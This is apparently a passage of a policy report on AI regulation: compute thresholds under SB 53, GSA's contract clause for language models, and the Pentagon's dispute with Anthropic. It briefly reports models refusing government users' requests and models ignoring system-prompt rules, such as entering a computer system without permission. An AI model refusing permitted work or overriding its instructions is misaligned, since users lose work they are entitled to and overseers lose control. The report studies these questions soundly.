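Australia now plans its own rules after OpenAI's Medicare breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November 2026 his government proposed a regulator that could penalise AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. Government agencies also recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

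### A threshold that leading models can pass under

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. But as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would then take 10^26 in 2026 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2027. Only the 2025 model would be a frontier model under SB 53, although all three would be equally capable.

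This has already happened, at least in part. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). SB 53 counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes these later stages too, according to a forum post (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*).

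Under the California definition, then, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models. What follows depends on whether the company has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold:

- If it has not, Anthropic is not a "frontier developer", and none of the duties apply to it.
- If it has, Anthropic must publish a framework and send the state its summaries of internal risk. But the framework, the reports on new models and the incident reports need only cover the models above the threshold. For the others, the law merely encourages developers to report incidents.

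The second case is more likely. A reply to the forum post points out that Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out that its largest models used more. Even so, Anthropic could legally release a model that advances the frontier without publishing any safety assessment of it. Anthropic does publish such assessments, but SB 53 was supposed to make them compulsory.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, the European figure, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). The change would cover more of the 2026 models, but it would not prevent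 the new threshold from becoming outdated in the same way.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which they mostly can't at present because developers generally keep their training compute secret. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt any recommendation. The European Commission can act faster because it can designate an individual model, but it first has to learn that the model is unusually capable.

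Other measures also have weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set voluntary limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a legal threshold based on it could miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI companies, as governments do with banks and insurers, instead of individual models. This would deal with the Anthropic case because the rules would cover all of a company's models, however it had trained them. SB 53 already has a revenue test, but it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. The proposal's weakness is that a smaller company may make a dangerous model, as SB 53's preamble acknowledges.

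### Models that anyone can download

The argument that rules need to bind only a few firms is weaker when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the leading Chinese systems, made by several companies, were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Many of these companies release their models' weights.

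Some such models also fall well below the compute thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. If each chip can perform a quadrillion operations a second and achieves a third of that in practice, the total is about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

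European law applies to foreign models on the EU market, but a regulator that orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded. A rule that binds only the leading American firms may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months. That delay could still be valuable, for example if it gives software companies time to repair flaws that the next open model will be able to find. Testing before release is also more important for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded.

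### Evidence on compliance and effects

There is little evidence yet on how well these laws work. SB 53's preamble says the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. A company that publishes one now might have done so without the law. The law's effect would be clearest when a company wanted to stop publishing or break a promise, but outsiders may never learn of such a case.

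California's first official summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027. It will be anonymised, and the law exempts the underlying reports from public records requests. By December 2026, Europe's AI Office had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time to judge how it would use them.

Even a company that follows the rules may not make its models much safer. The European code treats system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave across conversations, as something regulators can examine. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about whether they work. In some studies the instructions reduced unsafe answers, while in others models remained unsafe even when the instructions were explicit. A developer could accurately document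 an instruction never to enter a computer system without permission, and the model might still enter one without permission.

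## The contract terms on which US agencies buy language models

Congress has passed no counterpart to California's SB 53, but the federal government can set terms for language models when it buys them. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that ordered the 5,000 Tempos, began requiring a standard clause in its contracts for these models. The policy started as an attempt to keep "woke" answers out of government software, but the final clause deals much more with data, testing and changes of model.

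### From an executive order to a contract clause

In September 2024, the Biden administration issued guidance telling agencies that buy AI to use their contracts to manage risks to people's rights and safety, and to keep suppliers competing. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced this guidance with a memo that put more weight on speed and on American products.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that agencies buy (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI"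 (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Agencies must obtain enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Departments then instructed their own purchasing staff, as the Energy Department did in May with its *Acquisition Letter* (2026).

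GSA's clause also affects other agencies, because they order through its contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. GSA published a second draft in June, in its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and invited comments until 3 August. It released the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its published regulations that doesn't need formal rulemaking beforehand. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that lists these deviations, allows contracting staff to use new wording immediately. The AI clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is due to follow.

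### How the text changed

Several law firms compared the drafts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Alston & Bird describe the June version. The law firm Wiley covers the final version in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) quotes its main terms.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
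| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, unless the model is incidental or part of a common commercial product | When a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data |
| Content of answers | "Commercial efforts" to follow both unbiased AI principles | Principles kept, with a ban on embedding partisan judgements | "Reasonable efforts" at factual and objective answers |
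| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Preference for models from US companies | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs if it broke the principles | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
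| Other firms bound | Any firm that provides or operates the AI system | Firms in four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The Pentagon wanted similar freedom in its dispute with Anthropic. GSA had pulled back from this broad licence by June.

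### Reasonable efforts at factual answers

The final clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. Reasonable efforts are easier to show than a guarantee is to meet, because a contractor that tested its model and corrected the errors it found could defend itself even if the model later gave a false answer.

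The phrase "unbiased AI principles" no longer appears in most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But contractors must still supply, on request, documents and test methods related to the principles, which the clause no longer lists. The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

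Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what that last phrase means, and fears officials could use it to reject suppliers over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a similar group, thinks an official could also stretch the wording on objectivity to pressure a vendor, but he considers the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

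GSA could not repeal the executive order, which still binds agencies. The day after the clause became mandatory, the Pentagon issued guidance that applies both of the original principles. It gives contracting staff three templates for choosing what information to demand, telling bidders what to submit, and wording the contract. Departments may adapt the templates, but Harper reports that compliance with the order is mandatory. A company could therefore sell the same model to a civilian agency under a contract that requires accuracy and to the Army under one that requires ideological neutrality.

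### Testing, suspension and changes of model

The government may run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. This right is stronger than access to a demonstration, because the supplier's settings and instructions can make the installed product behave differently. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for these tests.

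An agency can suspend use of the model for any reason, including dissatisfaction with the results. This right is most useful when the agency has paid for a fixed subscription and wants staff to stop using the model immediately. An agency that pays by use can stop paying for the model by no longer using it.

An agency that ends a contract may have to pay to remove the model from its other software and move the work elsewhere. If it terminates a $2 million order for cause and spends $800,000 on this, the supplier's liability is capped at 25 percent of the order, or $500,000, and the agency pays the other $300,000. The cap makes the risk easier for a small company to insure or absorb, but it also weakens the penalty for a serious failure.

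Language models change more often than most things governments buy. Under the clause, a supplier that replaces a model must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. If a change materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its answers worse, the contractor must tell the government within seven days.

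The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so staff may have relied on worse answers before the notice arrives. A contractor that tests thoroughly will also have more to report than one that tests little. The agency's own tests can partly remedy these problems, provided it repeats them after each update.

The trial period for a new model may make little difference to agencies that buy directly from a large developer. Zava notes that Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Claude models in November 2026, and recommended a newer one. The trial period should help more where a supplier would otherwise switch models without warning. But a contractor that resells another company's model cannot keep the old one running. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes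 available.

### Data that suppliers may not use

Both drafts gave the government ownership of what its staff put into a model, what the model produced, and anything a supplier built specially for the government, while the supplier kept the underlying model. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the June draft expressly barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve a model, including one run by another company. The March draft also barred suppliers from using the data for advertising or business strategy. The ban on training protects citizens whose tax or health records an agency holds, but it also means that federal contracts can't attract suppliers with training data, as Chinese police contracts did with video data.

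The final clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The definition covers records that are revealing only in combination, as Tillipman had proposed at a listening session in July. For example, an outsider might infer from thousands of log entries showing a sudden rise in chatbot use by a sanctions office that the government was preparing new sanctions, even though a single entry may reveal nothing.

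When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data, including copies, backups and the weights of any model it adjusted with the data, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The supplier must also document the deletion, though an agency would find it hard to prove that no copy remained.

### Open models and subcontractors

The clause distinguishes three kinds of openness. For a fully open model, the developer publishes the design, weights, code and training data. For an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights but not the code and data used to train it. An open component is a piece of open-source software within a larger system.

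Contractors do not have to pass the requirements on foreign ownership and control down to fully open models or open components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can look for deliberate manipulation more easily when they can inspect the training data. The exception will help few suppliers, because most developers of downloadable models, including the leading Chinese ones, keep their training data private.

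The clause on subcontractors applies to companies that handle the government's data. If a contractor builds a document-search tool on a model downloaded from Meta and runs the model on its own servers, Meta never receives the documents, so the clause does not bind Meta. If the contractor instead sends each question to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI handles government data and must accept the relevant terms.

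This solves a problem that Nvidia raised over the summer. The June draft gave firms duties based on their role, but a developer that had only published a model could not meet duties concerning data it never saw. Nvidia argued that agencies would therefore have to exclude open models. But the solution also limits how much the government can influence model developers. A contractor that downloaded a model can only adjust it afterwards, so it can do little to follow an instruction to "train" the model for accuracy.

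### What suppliers asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft of the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP 2026) complained that nobody could tell when a language model had "processed" government data. The final version applies only if the model is a material feature of what the government buys, and it doesn't apply if a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, wanted the duties on unbiased AI limited to "commercially reasonable efforts", and the final version comes close to that.

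Other requests failed. Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it did not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA kept contractors responsible, although they must now use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, asked for a phased timetable, but GSA allowed about three weeks between publishing the text and making it mandatory.

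The changes seem to be only partly a concession to industry. Anex-Ries also thought the final version gave a stronger foundation for protecting government data. His organisation had joined other civil liberties groups in objecting to the unbiased AI principles. GSA kept the right to test and broadened the right to suspend. Its biggest concession was on political neutrality, which was the policy's original purpose and its hardest part to define.

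### What an agency can verify

An agency can test a language model's factual accuracy, much as Apollo's engineers tested each delivery of chips, but it needs many questions to detect a small change. Suppose an update raises a model's error rate from 5 percent to 6 percent. If the agency asks 1,000 new questions before the update and another 1,000 after it, it should expect about 50 errors and then 60. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two such tests by about 10, so the agency cannot tell whether the model has become worse. With 10,000 questions each time, it should expect about 500 errors and then 600, while chance typically changes the difference by only about 32, so the decline would be fairly clear.

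New test questions are important because a supplier could train its model on old ones. The March draft treated the tests as the government's confidential data and did not require the government to show them to the supplier. Secrecy protects the tests but makes the results harder for a supplier to contest. This is a minor problem for factual questions such as the boiling point of water, where both sides can look up the answer, but a serious one for ideological content, because a supplier cannot correct a fault that officials have not defined.

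Documents are weaker evidence of how a model behaves than tests are. Neumann and colleagues examined how the executive order treats system prompts. Using a system prompt to govern a model assumes that the text shows what the system is supposed to do and that the model will follow it. Some of the research they reviewed found that models follow built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user sets. Other research found that a system prompt can itself introduce or strengthen bias.

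The agency may not see all the instructions given to the model. A developer can set some and an application firm can add others, without either seeing everything the other has written. The Pentagon's guidance notes that a contractor close to the original developer can usually provide more information than one further down the supply chain. Developers can also change a prompt quickly, so documentation that was accurate when the agency signed the contract may soon be out of date.

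For AI agents, the clause requires a summary of the actions and sources that the system records. It states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The record can show that an agent opened a file or consulted a website, but it is much less useful for finding out why the agent chose one website over another.

### Whether the government is a large enough customer

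Federal AI contracts have grown significantly, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), but the largest developers earn most of their money elsewhere. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI expected to reach more than $20 billion in annualised revenue by the end of that year. Even if the department had spent the full amount in 12 months, it would have provided only about 1 percent of revenue at that rate. This excludes any other federal sales OpenAI made, but the government was a far more important customer in the early microchip market.

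The prices also suggest that suppliers value federal customers for more than immediate revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA announced a 40 percent discount on use of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. A company may accept low prices because officials get used to its product, or because federal approval reassures other customers.

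These motives give the government more influence than its spending alone would. But a discount without a minimum purchase is almost the opposite of the vaccine commitment, because Anthropic cannot count on any particular volume of federal sales to pay for changing its models.

Government terms are also less likely to spill over to private customers than they were with car parts, because a software company can give agencies a different system prompt or a separately adjusted version at little cost and leave its public product unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic already had versions for government customers before Trump signed the order. The clause's requirements on data and access concern the service around a model, and a supplier can meet most of them without retraining the model.

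It is unclear whether any supplier has changed its public model because of the policy. By early December 2026 the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, too short for a fair test. The executive order has had longer to take effect, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their public models in the autumn of 2025. But private customers also dislike slanted answers, so the timing is weak evidence that the order prompted the tests. A better test would compare the public and government versions of several models on the same political questions, before and after each change in the rules.

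The contract terms may spread more easily than any change to the models. Zava recommends that private companies copy the trial period for new models and the right to test the installed system, but warns that these companies lack GSA's bargaining power. If enough customers demanded these rights, developers might keep old models running for longer and make their products easier to test. These changes would improve how firms sell AI but would not favour software for stroke care over software for billing.

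### Should public buyers act as regulators?

The law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments expect too much of their purchasing staff. Public buyers often lack the technical skill to judge an AI system, and where no independent standards exist, they tend to rely on the industry's. They also have a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants to use AI to save money is also supposed to protect citizens from it. Sanchez-Graells would give the task of protecting citizens to an independent authority.

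GSA's clause partly supports this view. The March draft let suppliers use their existing commercial documents, which they write themselves, to show that they complied. GSA was also negotiating discounts with developers while it drafted the terms that would bind them. And the clause mainly protects the government as a user. Someone who loses a benefit because of a model's mistake is not a party to the contract, and the agency holds the right to suspend the model.

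Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that an agency makes policy when it buys a machine-learning system, whether or not officials recognise it, because choices about the system's design can determine how the agency treats people. They want agencies to involve technical experts and the public before making these choices. On this view, a benefits office would still have to decide which mistakes it will tolerate in the software it buys, even if AI were left to a separate regulator.

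The two positions are easier to combine for some terms than for others. An agency knows which of its records are sensitive and what its staff need when a model changes, so it is well placed to set terms on both. It has no similar expertise in political neutrality, the subject on which GSA's first attempt fared worst. An independent body could develop tests of accuracy and bias for all agencies, and each agency could then decide how accurate a model must be for its own work.

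GSA took two rounds of comments, which is some of the public involvement that Mulligan and Bamberger want. But it then made the clause mandatory before formal rulemaking, and Palantir disputes the agency's authority to impose such a rule across the government. A future administration could use the same quick procedure to replace the clause. Suppliers have already seen the White House change its guidance on buying AI several times since 2024, so they have good reason to meet the current terms with settings they can easily reverse rather than by retraining a model.

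## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

GSA dropped its demand that it be allowed any lawful use of a model, but the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, did not. When Anthropic refused such terms, the administration tried to exclude the company from much more than its own contract.

### Two restrictions that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance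 of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

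Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise name Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and told him they were "very close".

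### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two procurement laws. One, from 2010, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a federal court in California and the one under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

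In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other developer's opaque model. The difference, it said, was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

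Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk. That law requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures, and she found nothing in the record showing that it had.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied partly on restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's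 design" to prevent work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A developer can do this without remote access by training a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

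Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Anthropic did not fit the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority's reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Michael's friendly email and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They fit the majority's explanation better, since a buyer fighting over a contract term might well threaten a supplier and keep negotiating. But if the contract term was the real issue, Henderson's objection becomes important, because it is less clear that a law about sabotage and manipulation should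 apply.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two sides had not announced a settlement.

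### Who decides what the military may do

The Pentagon has good reasons to refuse restrictions from a supplier. Soldiers need to know that their equipment will work, and a phrase such as "mass surveillance" leaves room for disagreement in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Commanders under attack may have no time for such a call. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, also answer to voters for how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

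Anthropic also has good reasons to refuse to sell Claude without restrictions. It knows how its models fail, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law offers limited protection. For example, it may be lawful for an analyst to read one person's public posts and look up that person's movements in commercially available data. Software could do the same for millions of people and produce a detailed profile of each.

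The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect, although the Pentagon could still object to giving a supplier any say over military decisions.

Either side could have acted on these arguments by ending the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose one. It is harder to decide whether the government may also stop other companies from using Claude.

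### Losing a sale and losing a market

The table shows how far each measure reached.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the Pentagon's own use of Claude | The Pentagon and Anthropic | Lawful, if the Pentagon follows ordinary procurement rules |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |
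| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers of national security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's announcement | Every company doing business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Blocked by the California court |

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer makes both fighters and airliners. If the Pentagon only stops buying Claude itself, the manufacturer can go on using it for both. Under the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, the manufacturer cannot use Claude on the fighter contract but can still use it for airliners. Hegseth's announcement would have made the manufacturer choose between doing any business with Anthropic and doing business with the military. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority to require this.

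The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have paid $100 million a year. Anthropic said its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025 and reached $14 billion in February 2026, so the contract's share would have fallen from about 2 percent to 0.7 percent. A customer that small would normally have little power to make a supplier abandon a policy the supplier considers essential.

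The government gained much more leverage by excluding Anthropic from other companies' work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the contract could have paid per year on average. The estimate is the company's own and includes measures that Lin blocked, so the remaining designation should cost less. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation in April, it called the risk to Anthropic "relatively contained".

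The label can also deter customers it does not legally bind. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude completely than to prove that nobody used it on a military project.

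### What the pressure changed

The Pentagon found other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". A limit that depends on existing law gives the Pentagon more freedom than an outright prohibition in the contract, even though Altman's principles sound similar to Anthropic's restrictions.

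Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports. Any company that signed a new contract after Hegseth's January order presumably had to accept "any lawful use".

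The Pentagon was slow to stop using Claude, which suggests that Anthropic had some leverage of its own. The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed that date because so many of its systems used the model, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of BBC reporting. Those systems included Maven, a data platform run by Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence. The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

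Anthropic changed its terms for the military, but it made its main concessions during the negotiations, before the threats. The public record does not show that it gave up either of the last two restrictions afterwards. Anthropic's separate government models, called Claude Gov, also let it meet many military needs without changing what it sold to everyone else. There is no clear sign that the dispute changed its public models.

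Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. GSA announced its discount on Claude in October, the same month the BBC reported the Pentagon's withdrawal. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration not fully united on the company. An agency may have few alternative suppliers for an ability it wants, which weakens any threat to exclude one of them.

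### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

The Pentagon used its position as a customer against Anthropic's safety restrictions. Supporters of public purchasing often assume that the government will instead ask for safer or more useful products than the market would provide. Chinese police purchases had already shown that a state may buy AI for surveillance, but the Pentagon was also trying to remove a supplier's limit.

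The White House had already replaced Biden's guidance on managing AI risks through contracts. The Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement under Trump, when Anthropic's two restrictions were in force, and within months demanded their removal. A company that redesigns a product to suit one set of officials may therefore find that their successors, or even the same officials, later want the opposite.

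Exclusion could also influence companies that never have a public dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The majority would reply that the secretary still needs a reasonable basis for fearing that a supplier will interfere with its product. But a start-up that depends on defence contractors may not want to test this in court. It could drop a restriction before negotiations begin or avoid military work, and outsiders would probably never find out why.

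The restrictions were also a fragile protection for the public. Americans who might be surveilled were not parties to the contract, and Anthropic could have dropped the restrictions at any time. The Pentagon could also avoid them by switching suppliers. If Congress banned the same uses, the ban would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer allow those uses.

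## Why government purchases steer some industries and not others

The government's share of demand partly explains why its purchases changed some industries and not others, though there are exceptions. A chip maker that refused to sell to the government in 1962 would have had no other customers. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the contract provided less than 1 percent of the company's revenue.

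| Case | Tool | Public share of demand | Suppliers | What the buyer specified | Could the buyer check it? | Did it reach private customers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microchips, 1962–1968 | Purchases | 100%, falling to 37% | Many | Performance; for Apollo, one simple gate | Yes | Yes |
| Network software, 1990 | Purchasing rule | No figure | Many firms and universities | Named protocols | The purchase, but hardly the use | No |
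| Safer cars, 1967 models | Purchase standards | About 1% at most | A few large carmakers | Safety devices | Yes | Yes, with a general law on the way |
| Airbags, 1985 | Order for 5,000 cars | Under 0.1% of new cars, over 40% of those with airbags | One bidder | A driver airbag | Yes | Slowly, and mostly after a general rule |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Advance market commitment | High in poor countries; no overall figure | Two, later three | Strains covered and a maximum price | Yes | Not the aim |
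| British AI chips, 2026 | Early purchase | Tiny | Three chosen firms | Performance | Yes | Too early to know |
| Medical AI in the US | Medicare payment | No figure | Many | A service with a billing code | Accuracy, but rarely long-term benefit | Partly, through private insurers |
| Chinese facial recognition | Police contracts | No figure | 7,837 | Systems that store and match faces | Probably | Yes |
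| Language models for US agencies | Contract clause | About 1% for OpenAI in 2025 | A few developers, many resellers | Accuracy, data handling, notice of changes | Partly | No clear sign |
| Claude for the Pentagon | Contract terms, then exclusion | About 2%, falling to 0.7% | One, with a few rivals | "All lawful uses" | The wording, yes | No clear sign |

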